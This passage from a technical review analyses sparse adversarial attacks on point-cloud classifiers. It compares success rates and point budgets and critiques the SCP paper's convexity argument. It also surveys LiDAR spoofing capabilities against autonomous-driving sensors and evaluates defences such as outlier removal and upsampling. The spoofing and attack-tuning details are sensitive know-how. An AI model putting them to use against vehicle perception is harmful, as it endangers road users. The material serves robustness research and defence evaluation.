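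### Why the search gets stuck

A gradient method climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may be much lower than the highest one. Arya and colleagues argue that both limits make the method more likely to get stuck at a low peak. The distance limit blocks routes that pass outside the permitted region, and the point limit leaves few coordinates to adjust. An attack that adds 25 points can adjust 75 coordinates, whereas a dense attack on 1,024 points can adjust 3,072. With more coordinates, it is usually more likely that some direction still increases the loss.

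The shape of the permitted region probably adds to the problem. If the original points are scattered at random over the surface, some gaps between them are much wider than 0.05. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the balls are likely to form many separate regions, while at 0.1 most would merge. An added point can cross a gap only if its step is longer than half the gap's width, because projection otherwise returns it to the side it came from. A step of 0.01 can therefore cross gaps of up to 0.02, and a step of 0.1 gaps of up to 0.2.

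Arya and colleagues observed that when two added points come close together, one overshadows the other's contribution to the loss. The points tended to spread out as the attack progressed.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the same difficulty in an attack on a car's laser scanner (LiDAR). The attacker could change only three variables: the rotation, distance and height scale of a small pattern of false points. The loss was noisy over short distances and almost flat over long ones. An ordinary optimiser produced a false obstacle in front of the car in 18.9% of cases on average, and starting it from many positions raised this to 43.3%. VSA instead uses a single start and relies on its long early steps.

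### Exchanging points for distance

Arya and colleagues' results against PointNet on ModelNet40 show the trade-off between the point budget and the distance budget. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Points added | Success at ε = 0.05 | Success at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36.5% | 88.5% |
| 50 | 59.5% | – |
| 100 | 77.6% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 88.4% | – |
| 400 | 93.9% | – |

An attack limited to 25 points and a distance of 0.1 fools PointNet about as often as one limited to 200 points and a distance of 0.05, so halving the distance requires about eight times as many points for a similar success rate. Extra points also help less as the limit rises. Going from 25 to 50 points raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, while going from 200 to 400 raises it by 5.5.

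The exchange rate depends on the network:

| Network and dataset | 25 points, 0.05 | 100 points, 0.05 | 25 points, 0.1 | 100 points, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 21.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 97.0% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 12.6% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 59.0% | 84.7% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

Quadrupling the number of points makes up for halving the distance limit on DGCNN, and almost does on PointNet++. The factor would be exactly four if success depended only on $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, the limit that the two budgets together place on the L2 norm. For example, 25 points within 0.1 and 100 points within 0.05 both give a limit of 0.5. On PointNet, distance matters more than this formula predicts, probably because an added point affects PointNet mainly by raising a maximum, and a point close to the surface has features similar to those of the points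 already there. In DGCNN, an added point can also change the features of its neighbours, even if it lies close to them.

These rates come from only two distances, so they may not hold at others. They also apply only to undefended classifiers, since removing outliers or high-saliency points before classification stops most of these attacks.

The point-adding attack of Kim and colleagues had an 89.01% success rate with an average of 38 points per object, while VSA reached 59.5% with a limit of 50 points at $\varepsilon=0.05$. These rates are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues' attack penalizes added points instead of capping them, so it can use 150 points on a difficult object and still have a low average if several easy ones need only ten each. VSA cannot exceed 50 points on any object, even if it uses fewer on others. Kim and colleagues' attack can also vary the distance from object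 to object. A fair comparison would count how many of their successful clouds stay within both of VSA's limits.

Arya and colleagues compared VSA with two attacks to which they could apply the same limits. The point-attach method from *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) caps the number of added points and their Chamfer distance from the cloud. With a limit of 100 added points and a distance of 0.1, it fooled PointNet on 36.9% of objects. Liu and colleagues' adversarial sticks succeeded on 33.9%, and VSA succeeded on 99.5%.

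The gap is partly because those attacks were designed for different conditions. Arya and colleagues describe the point-attach method as a targeted attack, which is a harder task, and do not explain how they adapted it. Liu and colleagues let their sticks extend up to 0.5 along each axis, so a limit of 0.1 removes most of the sticks' intended length.

### Constant steps and a shrinking boundary

Arya and colleagues also tested several variants against PointNet at $\varepsilon=0.05$. One of them, the variable boundary attack, starts with a distance limit of $2\varepsilon$ and tightens it to $\varepsilon$ during the search, so that a good solution under the loose limit serves as a starting point for the strict one.

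| Variant | 25 points | 100 points | 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 32.6% | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| Shrinking boundary | 34.2% | 69.8% | 87.5% |
| Decreasing step size, short first steps | 30.5% | 70.1% | 90.6% |
| VSA | 36.5% | 77.6% | 93.9% |
| VSA with shrinking boundary | 37.4% | 76.4% | 94.5% |

The printed formula for the boundary also lacks the iteration number. Taken literally, it would keep the limit just below 0.1 throughout, and the final clouds could exceed the stated limit of 0.05. The program probably did not do this, because the shrinking boundary reached 69.8% with 100 points, close to the constant-step result and far below the 99.5% that VSA achieved with an actual limit of 0.1.

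Decreasing the step size is not enough by itself to improve the attack. With 25 points, the variant whose steps fell from 0.025 to 0.01 did worse than a constant step of 0.04. The long first steps seem to account for most of the improvement. With 100 points, VSA starts with steps ten times as long as those of the constant-step version, so its gain of 10.6 percentage points comes from both the step length and the schedule. Arya and colleagues do not report results for a constant step of 0.1, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

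The results suggest that VSA's advantage does not come simply from longer steps letting the points cover more ground. When VSA ran for only 100 steps with 100 points, the steps added up to about 5.2 units per point before projection. The variant with short first steps ran for 500 steps, which added up to about 6.2 units. VSA still had the higher success rate, 73.9% against 70.1%, and the result with 25 points was similar. This supports the view that long steps help the search escape poor local optima.

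VSA is also fast. After 25 steps with 100 points, it already reached 67.0%, the same rate as the constant-step version after 500.

A decreasing step size also improved the two rival attacks. With a limit of 100 points and a distance of 0.1, the point-attach method rose from 36.9% to 42.7% and the sticks from 33.9% to 48.4%. For the sticks, Arya and colleagues also increased the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 2, so that gain again combines the effects of longer steps and a new schedule.

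### Limits set by LiDAR hardware

Attacks on real sensors give a physical reason for a hard point budget. A LiDAR fires laser pulses and calculates distances from the time their reflections take to return. A spoofing device fires its own pulses at the sensor, which then records points where there is no object. The device can inject only a limited number of points into each scan, and an attack that merely penalizes extra points could exceed that number.

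The number of points an attacker can inject into a LiDAR scan has grown quickly. An early device injected 10 into a scan from the Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-laser sensor. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports about 100, of which 60 were reliable, and later work reached 200. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 into a VLP-16 scan. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports over 16,500, using electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, injected at least 1,000 when attacking a vehicle moving at 60 km/h.

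When the budget is small, the positions of the points matter more. In the 2019 experiments, adding optimised patterns of 60 points to recorded scans made the driving software Baidu Apollo detect a false obstacle in about 75% of cases. None of 100 random patterns of 160 points had this effect. With thousands of points, the attacker may not need to exploit the network. A nearby car appears as about 2,000 points in a scan, so a device that can place 6,000 can reproduce the whole car.

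However, attackers cannot choose the positions of false points on many sensors. In the 2023 tests of seven LiDAR models, they could do so only on the VLP-16. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which prevents the attacker from synchronising with them. The Livox Horizon recorded over 19,000 false points, but at positions the attacker could not control, and the Ouster OS1-32 recorded only 28.

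Even on the VLP-16 lidar, injected points missed their intended positions by about 10 cm within a single scan. If a car 5 metres long were scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, that error would be about 0.04, which is most of a distance budget of 0.05. An injected point must also lie along one of the sensor's beams, and it can hide real points behind it. Neither applies to VSA, so its success rates do not apply directly to a spoofing device.

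Current tests allow more points than VSA but far fewer than the maximum capacities. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for object detectors in driving scenes, simulates attacks with 100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 injected points. Its sensor model has about 170,000 beam directions, so even 1,000 points would affect only about 0.6% of them.

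## Choosing points that act together

The effect of changing one point can depend on which other points change. Deleting one of two identical critical points has no effect unless the other is also deleted, and in VSA, two added points that come close together weaken each other's effect. Ranking points by gradient ignores these interactions, while L1 and group penalties can capture them only indirectly, through optimisation. *Less Is More*, which Tang, Hao and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, presents an attack that checks how points interact before moving any of them.

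The sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP) attack had a 100% success rate against all four classifiers tested, moving between 34 and 62 of the 1,024 points in ModelNet40 objects. The evidence that cooperation between points explains this success is much weaker.

### How SCP selects its points

In SCP, the attacker minimises a misclassification loss, such as the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss. The second derivatives of this loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Each entry measures how the slope along one coordinate changes as another coordinate changes. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. The entries for any chosen set of points form a smaller block of the matrix.

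The selection has three stages:

1. Keep the 256 points with the longest loss gradients as candidates.
2. Build a set from these candidates, adding a point only if the set's block of the Hessian stays positive definite. This means that the loss curves upwards in every direction in which the selected points can move.
3. Also admit points that fail this test by a tiny margin, to allow for rounding errors.

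SCP then optimises the positions of only the selected points. It minimises the misclassification loss plus a distance penalty, taking 500 gradient steps in each of ten rounds of bisection.

The second stage uses a shortcut called the Schur complement. Let $A$ be the block for the points already in the set, $C$ the candidate's own 3×3 block, and $B$ the entries that link the two. If $A$ is positive definite, the enlarged block is positive definite exactly when

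$$C-B^\top A^{-1}B$$

is positive definite too. SCP admits the candidate if the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is above $-10^{-6}$.

With one coordinate per point, the enlarged block is a 2×2 matrix, for example

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&b\\b&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The Schur complement is then $2-b^2/2$. The candidate passes for $b=1$, where the complement is 1.5, and fails for $b=3$, where it is −2.5, because the loss then curves downwards when one coordinate increases and the other decreases by the same amount. Because $b$ is squared, $b=-1$ gives the same result as $b=1$.

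### Convexity and the printed inequality

Tang and colleagues call a set of moves cooperative if

$$L\Big(P+\sum_i\alpha_i\delta_i\Big)>\sum_i\alpha_i\,L(P+\delta_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ moves only point $i$, and the positive weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. They state that this holds if the loss is strictly convex, which is what the Hessian test is meant to ensure. In fact, strict convexity guarantees the opposite. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged change is below the average of the separate losses, so the sign should be "<".

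The ">" printed in the definition is probably a mistake, because both the Hessian test and the attacker's goal of minimising the loss fit "<". A ">" would suit an attacker who maximises ordinary cross-entropy, but that attacker would need a concave loss and a negative definite block.

Even with the sign corrected, the inequality does not test whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. It compares an average of the moves, in which each point travels only part of its distance, with the average result of moving one point at a time. A simple loss with two coordinates shows the difference:

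$$L(u,v)=6-2u-2v+u^2+b\,uv+v^2$$

Its Hessian is the 2×2 matrix above. The loss starts at 6, and moving either coordinate alone by 1 lowers it to 5. If the two effects were additive, moving both coordinates by 1 would lower the loss to 4.

| $b$ | Schur complement | Passes the test | Loss after half of each move | Loss after both full moves | Extra reduction from moving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
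| 1 | 1.5 | Yes | 4.75 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | Yes | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | Yes | 4.25 | 3 | 1 |
| −3 | −2.5 | No | 3.75 | 1 | 3 |

All four rows satisfy the corrected inequality, because the loss after half of each move is below 5. But the test accepts a pair whose points interfere with each other ($b=1$) and a pair whose points do not interact ($b=0$), and it rejects the pair whose points reinforce each other most ($b=-3$). A large $b$ of either sign lowers the Schur complement, so the test favours points that interact weakly relative to their own curvature.

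The last column matches the definition of interaction in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which is the joint contribution of two parts of a perturbation minus their individual contributions. The parts reinforce each other when this value is positive and weaken each other when it is negative. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) shows that, under a simplifying assumption about the loss, the interactions add up to $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the whole perturbation and $H$ is the Hessian.

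In that work, the attacker tries to raise the loss, so a positive $\delta^\top H\delta$ helps. In SCP, the attacker tries to lower the loss, so a positive term hinders the attack. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, any joint move lowers it by less than the gradients predict. The claim that a positive definite block amplifies the attack would therefore make more sense if the program calculated the Hessian of ordinary cross-entropy, which the attacker wants to raise.

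Tang and colleagues also checked pairs of points in PointNet. For each perturbed point, they counted how many others satisfied the printed inequality with it and how many satisfied the reverse. The printed inequality held far more often, and a few points satisfied it with over a hundred others. If the loss were strictly convex across the region, every pair would satisfy the reverse. The counts would fit the theory if this check used ordinary cross-entropy and the selection used its negative, but the paper uses the same symbol for the loss in both.

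A more direct check would be to calculate the average interaction over all pairs of points. Calculating the interaction of one particular pair exactly takes a great deal of computation, but Wang and colleagues derive a simple formula for the average. It requires the classifier's output for the original cloud, the full attack, each point moved alone, and the attack with each point left out in turn. For 34 points, that is only 70 evaluations per object.

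In tests on images, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations with larger interactions were less likely to fool other networks, and that penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer. If SCP does select points that cooperate strongly, its clouds may transfer poorly. Tang and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

### Curvature in piecewise-linear networks

Many point-cloud classifiers consist largely of linear layers, ReLU activations and maximums. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) points out that the class scores of a network with piecewise-linear activations are linear in the input within a small enough region, so they can be written as $W^\top x+b$. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

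$$H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in ReLU networks, this loss almost never curves downwards as the input changes. It also found that the number of classes limits the rank of the Hessian. A positive definite block must have full rank, so on ModelNet40, which has 40 classes, it could cover at most 40 coordinates, or 13 whole points. But SCP selected 34 points (102 coordinates) on PointNet. For the 15 classes of ScanObjectNN, the limit would be five points, but SCP selected 32.

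The other likely choices of loss would make the test even harder to pass. With negative cross-entropy, which Tang and colleagues give as an example, all the signs flip and no point could pass the strict test. A loss built directly from the raw class scores, like the one Xiang and colleagues used, would have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

The full PointNet can exceed these limits because its alignment networks multiply the points by matrices that depend on the points, which adds curvature that the formula leaves out. Point Transformer's self-attention also adds curvature. Even so, the selection on PointNet may depend largely on the alignment networks, the tolerance or rounding errors. When the classifier is very confident, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is close to zero, and a fixed tolerance of $10^{-6}$ can admit points with almost no curvature.

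Second derivatives also don't capture an important kind of interaction in PointNet. Moving two points may change the label only because a third point then supplies a maximum in the pooling layer. The derivatives at the original cloud don't reflect this switch because it happens only after the points have moved some distance.

### Results on four classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested SCP on PointNet, DGCNN, the original Point Transformer and Mamba3D, a classifier based on a state-space model, which processes the points as a sequence. They compared it with several sparse attacks, including that of Kim and colleagues. These are the results on ModelNet40:

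| Classifier | SCP: success rate | SCP: points | Kim and colleagues' attack: success rate | Kim and colleagues' attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100% | 34 | 89.38% | 36 |
| DGCNN | 100% | 62 | 73.64% | 138 |
| Point Transformer | 100% | 52 | 54.69% | 207 |
| Mamba3D | 100% | 49 | 73.32% | 74 |

On ScanObjectNN, SCP again succeeded every time, with 32, 60, 53 and 51 points respectively. It improves most on the earlier attack on DGCNN and Point Transformer, where features depend on neighbouring points. Interactions between points should matter most in these networks, but the earlier attack's settings could also explain the pattern, since Kim and colleagues chose them for PointNet and they may suit the other networks poorly.

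Tang and colleagues also compared SCP with five dense attacks, all of which reached 100%. SCP used 50 points to their 1,024, which is about 20 times fewer, though Tang and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude.

SCP had the lowest Chamfer distance in all eight combinations of classifier and dataset, but the lowest L2 norm in only four. On DGCNN with ModelNet40, its L2 norm was 1.378, slightly above the 1.348 of the best dense attack. If all 62 points moved equally far, each would have moved about 0.175, more than a sixth of the ball's radius. The low Chamfer distance suggests that many of these points moved along the surface and ended up near other original points, which adds little to Chamfer distance.

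Restricting the search to 256 candidates made it about eight times faster on all four classifiers. The greedy version, which uses this restriction, took 11.66 seconds on PointNet and 43.47 on Point Transformer, compared with 87.89 and 349.15 for a version that analysed the Hessian of the whole cloud. The number of selected points differed by at most one, so screening by gradient has little effect on sparsity. Because both versions use the Hessian, the comparison does not show whether the Hessian test is useful.

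### Fewer points or shorter moves

Tang and colleagues also limited the number of points that SCP could move on PointNet. The fourth column below gives the square root of the printed Hausdorff distance.

| Points moved | Success rate | Printed Hausdorff distance | Square root | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.0606 | 0.246 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.0268 | 0.164 | 0.440 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.0192 | 0.139 | 0.443 |
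| 20 | 99.2% | 0.00908 | 0.095 | 0.476 |
| About 30 | 100% | 0.00315 | 0.056 | 0.521 |

Most of the success comes from the first five points. Adding more mainly lets each point move less. The L2 norm hardly changes between two and ten points, so the attack spreads a perturbation of similar size over more of the cloud.

The printed Hausdorff distances are almost certainly squared. If a perturbation of 34 points has an L2 norm of 0.521, at least one point must move by 0.089 or more. If 0.00315 were the unsquared Hausdorff distance, every moved point would have to land almost exactly on an original point, although neighbouring points are typically about 0.05 apart. Its square root, about 0.056, is a much more plausible distance.

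If SCP's Hausdorff distance is squared, its points stray about three times as far as those in Kim and colleagues' attack on PointNet. The table of sparse attacks lists 0.0032 for SCP and 0.0188 for the earlier attack, but Kim and colleagues do not square their distances, and the square root of SCP's figure is about 0.056. Even if the objects in the earlier experiment were scaled to half the size of SCP's, correcting for this would only double the earlier attack's distance to about 0.038. SCP would therefore have a larger distance budget, along with its higher success rate and slightly lower point count.

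### Missing controls

Tang and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeds when the same optimiser moves the 34 points with the largest gradients, which would be the obvious control, or 34 random points. The benefit of the Hessian test is therefore unknown.

Ranking points individually can work well when an attack uses very few of them, as Tan and Kotthaus's single-point attack showed even with plain gradients. Their version that adds points in order of attribution succeeded every time on PointNet, using an average of two points according to one table and six according to another. Its Hausdorff distance was 0.819, over three times SCP's distance with two points if the SCP figure is squared. SCP penalises distance and this version did not, so SCP's shorter moves may come from the penalty rather than better selection.

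*RDPA* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that developed SPGA) selects 36 points by the shape of their surroundings and uses a trained network to move them. In a similar control, replacing just the selection rule with Zheng and colleagues' saliency ranking lowered the success rate on PointNet from 93.52% to 90.32%, a drop of only about three percentage points.

Differences in tuning could explain much of SCP's advantage. Tang and colleagues ran the earlier sparse attacks with their published settings but tuned SCP for the highest possible success rate. SCP also takes up to 5,000 gradient steps per object, compared with 250 for Kim and colleagues' attack. Settings matter for that attack. In Kim and colleagues' tests on ScanObjectNN, the choice of starting points alone changed the average number of moved points from 29 to 60. A fair comparison would tune both attacks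 for the same goal and give them the same number of steps.

### The same attacks in different papers

Published results for the older attacks also vary. The table compares success rates and point counts on ModelNet40.

| Attack | Classifier | Reported by | Success rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' attack | PointNet | Kim and colleagues | 89.38% | 36 |
| Same | PointNet | *Less Is More* | 89.38% | 36 |
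| Same | PointNet | Shi and colleagues | 89.41% | 38 |
| Same | DGCNN | Kim and colleagues | 62.16% | 107 |
| Same | DGCNN | *Less Is More* | 73.64% | 138 |
| Deleting critical points | PointNet | Shi and colleagues | 38.35% | 201 |
| Same | PointNet | *Less Is More* | 21.74% | 50 |

*Less Is More* gives figures for Kim and colleagues' attack on PointNet and for the adversarial sticks that match the original to the last printed digit on both datasets, including the distances. Tang and colleagues probably copied these rows from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the attacks, which would explain why the table appears to mix squared and unsquared distances.

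The DGCNN result clearly comes from a new run, because the success rate is 11 percentage points higher than in the original and the attack moves 31 more points. A differently trained DGCNN or a lower penalty for each selected point could produce this gap. The code may also differ, since the published formulas can be implemented in different ways.

The two point counts for Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack, which deletes critical points, differ by a factor of four, too much for ordinary variation. The result depends on when the program stops deleting and whether it recalculates the critical points as it goes. The row in *Less Is More* may not describe deletion. Its 50 points and 21.74% are close to the 50 points and 18.99% that Kim and colleagues reported for moving critical points instead of deleting them.

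Results for high-saliency points show a similar problem. *Less Is More* and Shi and colleagues both report deleting 200 of these points from PointNet's input, with similar success rates (60.47% and 62.87%) but very different Hausdorff distances (0.0025 and 0.1196). Squaring the larger distance gives 0.0143, still almost six times the smaller one, so the two papers must differ in more than whether they square the distance. The smaller distance nearly matches the 0.00248 that Kim and colleagues measured after moving high-saliency points.

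## What random dropping, outlier removal and resampling do to a sparse attack

Programs often thin out a point cloud, delete stray points or resample it to a standard size before classifying it. These steps can also serve as defences that need no retraining. Sparse attacks seem especially vulnerable to them, because they depend on a few points that may lie away from the surface. Random dropping, for example, cuts the success rate of Kim and colleagues' attack on PointNet from 89.41% to 17.60%. However, random dropping makes some deletion attacks stronger, and all these operations also affect points the attacker has not changed. In the tests below, the attacker optimises against the classifier without accounting for the preprocessing.

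### Random dropping

Random dropping, or simple random sampling (SRS), deletes randomly chosen points. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an independent random choice to keep or delete each point, but its tests delete exactly 500 of the 1,024 points, and later papers use the same number. Each point then stays with probability 524/1,024, or about 0.512.

| Changed points | Expected survivors | Chance that all survive | Chance that at least one survives |
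|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 26% | 76% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.5% | 97% |
| 36 | 18.4 | About 2 in 100 billion | Almost 100% |

When an attack changes 36 points, between 13 and 24 of them usually survive. Whether the attack still works depends on how well the remaining points can replace the lost ones. An attack that moves two points still works in 26% of cases if it needs both, and in 76% if either is enough. An attack that minimises its point count has few spare points, because each would add to the penalty. Kim and colleagues' altered clouds also tend to lie just across the boundary between two classes, which leaves little margin for losing points.

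Dense attacks also seem to depend on this margin. Xiang and colleagues' attack minimizes the change needed to succeed. In Zhou and colleagues' test, dropping 500 points from its adversarial clouds raised PointNet's accuracy on them from 0.7% to 64.7%. Liu and colleagues tested a dense attack that instead increases the loss as far as a fixed L2 limit allows. Dropping 200 points lowered its success rate only from 99.1% to 98.4%. The smaller number of dropped points explains part of the difference, but the larger margin probably explains much of the rest.

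The effect of deleting 500 points also depends on the size of the cloud. In a cloud of 2,048 points, each point stays with probability 0.756, so about 67 of SPGA's 89 changed points would remain. If an attacker adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024, each of the 1,124 points stays with probability 0.555.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of dropped points. As they dropped more points, the success rate of the targeted attack fell steeply. Accuracy on the attacked clouds peaked at 65.1% and then fell because the shapes were deteriorating. Accuracy on clean clouds fell throughout.

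### The role of benign points

In the earlier pooling example, moving point D raised the first maximum from 5 to 9. Adding any number of benign points would not undo that increase, because extra points never lower a maximum.

Extra points do help if the attacker has moved a critical point away. Suppose the attacker moves only A, which supplies the first maximum of 5, and A's new features are (1, 1, 2). The first maximum falls to 4, the value of the unmoved D. A benign point close to A's old position, with features (4.9, 1, 2), would raise it to 4.9.

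Deletion can undo a raised maximum. If random dropping removes the moved D but keeps A, the first maximum returns to 5. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) uses this to explain why deletion defences work. A gradient-based attack does not move points that supply no maximum. When a defence deletes the adversarial points, these unmoved points supply the maxima and still outline the object.

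Average pooling behaves differently. If $K$ of $n$ points each raise a feature by $\Delta$, the average rises by

$$\frac{K\Delta}{n}$$

so doubling the number of benign points roughly halves the effect of a sparse attack. Random dropping does not reduce the expected effect, because it removes adversarial and benign points in the same proportion: 36 of 1,024 points is 3.5%, and so is 18.4 of 524.

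In networks that compute each point's features from its neighbourhood, dropping points also changes the features of the points that remain. Removing about half the points leaves neighbours roughly 40% further apart. DGCNN still takes the same number of nearest neighbours for each point, so each neighbourhood covers about twice the area it did in training.

Random dropping can reduce a network's accuracy on clouds made to fool a different network. Zhou and colleagues tested DGCNN on clouds that an attacker had optimised against PointNet by moving points. DGCNN labelled 91.2% of them correctly, so the attack had little effect on it, but random dropping reduced its accuracy to 68.2%. PointNet++ fell less, from 89.5% to 82.9%.

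In their tests of RDPA, Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with clouds from another attack on PointNet. Dropping points raised DGCNN's error rate from 1.26% to 28.77% and that of the transformer PCT from 1.79% to 12.2%. They suggest that the damage to the object's structure makes adversarial clouds more effective. A simpler explanation is that these networks classify thinned clouds poorly, attacked or not.

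### Upsampling

None of these tests varies the number of benign points while leaving the adversarial ones alone. Upsampling comes closer. Zhou and colleagues used PU-Net, a neural network that turns a cloud into a denser one with evenly spread points. Their full defence, DUP-Net, removes outliers first and then upsamples. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40:

| Attack | No defence | Random dropping | Outlier removal | Upsampling | DUP-Net |
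|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Moving points, L2 penalty | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Adding points, Hausdorff penalty | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| Deleting 100 points | 63.2% | 56.4% | 60.0% | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| Deleting 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

The pattern fits the pooling example. Relative to the other defences, upsampling helps most when the attacker has deleted points, because new points can fill the gaps. It does little against added points, because the maxima they raised remain. The gain against moved points is larger than the example would predict. This may be because PU-Net, which calculates new coordinates for the whole cloud, also shifts adversarial points back towards the surface.

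Upsampling can greatly reduce other classifiers' accuracy. DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy on the transferred clouds from 91.2% to 40.7%. *APC* (2026) reports a similar problem on scanned objects from ScanObjectNN. Across five attacks that move or add points, DGCNN scored between 53.0% and 55.9% with DUP-Net, but between 81.9% and 83.4% with outlier removal alone. Since the DUP-Net scores hardly depend on the attack, the defence itself probably limits them.

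### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point $x_i$, it calculates the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in N_k(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

It then takes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over the cloud, and deletes every point with

$$d_i\ge\bar d+\alpha\sigma$$

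Zhou and colleagues set $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. They describe deleting points on both sides of the mean, but their formula has only the upper limit. A lower limit could also delete added points that lie almost on top of an original one.

Suppose $\bar d$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.015, which puts the threshold at 0.0665. A point whose two nearest neighbours are 0.05 away moves straight out from the surface. If it moves 0.02, its average distance to them becomes 0.054 and the filter keeps it, but if it moves 0.05, the average becomes 0.071 and the filter deletes it. A point that slides along the surface and stops among other points can move much further without being deleted.

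The filter also deletes benign points. If the values of $d_i$ followed a normal distribution, about 14% would exceed the threshold, or 139 points in a clean cloud of 1,024. Zhou and colleagues examined 300 attacked clouds, treating the 4% of points that had moved furthest as adversarial. In most clouds, these points made up a larger share of the points deleted by outlier removal than of those deleted at random.

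The threshold depends on the cloud, so adversarial points can shift it. In the example, a threshold of one standard deviation is 0.065. Ten stray points with an average neighbour distance of 0.8 would raise it to about 0.13. The filter would still delete all ten, but it would keep almost every benign point.

In 2019, Liu and colleagues tested a sparse attack adapted from an image attack called JSMA. It picks one point in each of ten steps and moves it by 0.5 along every axis. On 16 easily distinguished ModelNet40 classes, it fooled PointNet on 40.9% of the objects that the network had labelled correctly. With outlier removal, the error rate on the attacked clouds was 0.5%, lower than the 2.6% on clean clouds, probably because the filter deleted fewer benign points when obvious outliers were present.

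### A shorter distance can beat a longer one

Outlier removal can reverse the usual benefit of a larger distance budget. Arya and colleagues tested their point-adding attack, VSA, against a filter with $k=10$ and $\alpha=1$. These are its success rates on PointNet:

| Added points | Distance limit | No defence | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | – | 13.0% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 36.5% | 13.0% |
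| 25 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.025 | – | 28.0% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 77.6% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.5% |

An added point within 0.05 of the cloud can look like an ordinary one, because neighbouring points are usually that far apart, while a point 0.1 away tends to stand out. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.1 therefore cuts the success rate of a 25-point attack to 2.8% when the filter is used. That is below the 5.6% of clean objects that Liu and colleagues' PointNet mislabelled in 2020 after filtering with the same settings.

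Arya and colleagues observe that outlier removal is harder to evade with fewer points, because a few points hardly change the statistics of the cloud. In the earlier example, 25 stray points with an average neighbour distance of 0.15 would raise the threshold from 0.065 to about 0.074, while 100 of them would raise it to about 0.091. The higher threshold could then let points at moderate distances pass the filter. A sparse attack raises the threshold less, so it has to keep each point closer to the surface.

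### Salient-point removal

A point can affect the prediction strongly without being an outlier. Salient-point removal looks for such points using the classifier's gradients. Liu and colleagues (in both of their papers) give each point the score

$$s_i=\max_j\left\lVert\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert$$

where $f_j$ is the output for class $j$, and delete the points with the highest scores. An adversarial point that supplies many maxima is likely to have a high score wherever it lies.

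Deleting the most salient points stopped most of VSA's attacks. With 100 added points and a distance limit of 0.05, deleting 200 points reduced the success rate from 77.6% to 8.2%. With 25 added points, the success rate was at most 4.6% at every distance limit tested. The defence can delete more points than the attacker added, so even an imperfect saliency ranking may remove most of the added points.

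Deleting the most salient points works less well if other adversarial points can replace them. Liu and colleagues' adversarial sticks reached 13.7% with 100 points and a distance limit of 0.1, compared with 8.5% for VSA. The most salient points are usually at the ends of the sticks, and when the defence deletes them, the next points along each stick can take their place.

Benign critical points also have high scores, so the defence can cause errors on clean objects. In the 16-class test, deleting 100 points caused errors on only 0.7% of clean objects. On all 40 classes, deleting 200 points caused errors on 7.7% of the clean objects that PointNet had labelled correctly, and the corresponding rates were 10.2% for PointNet++ and 11.9% for DGCNN.

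### Farthest point sampling

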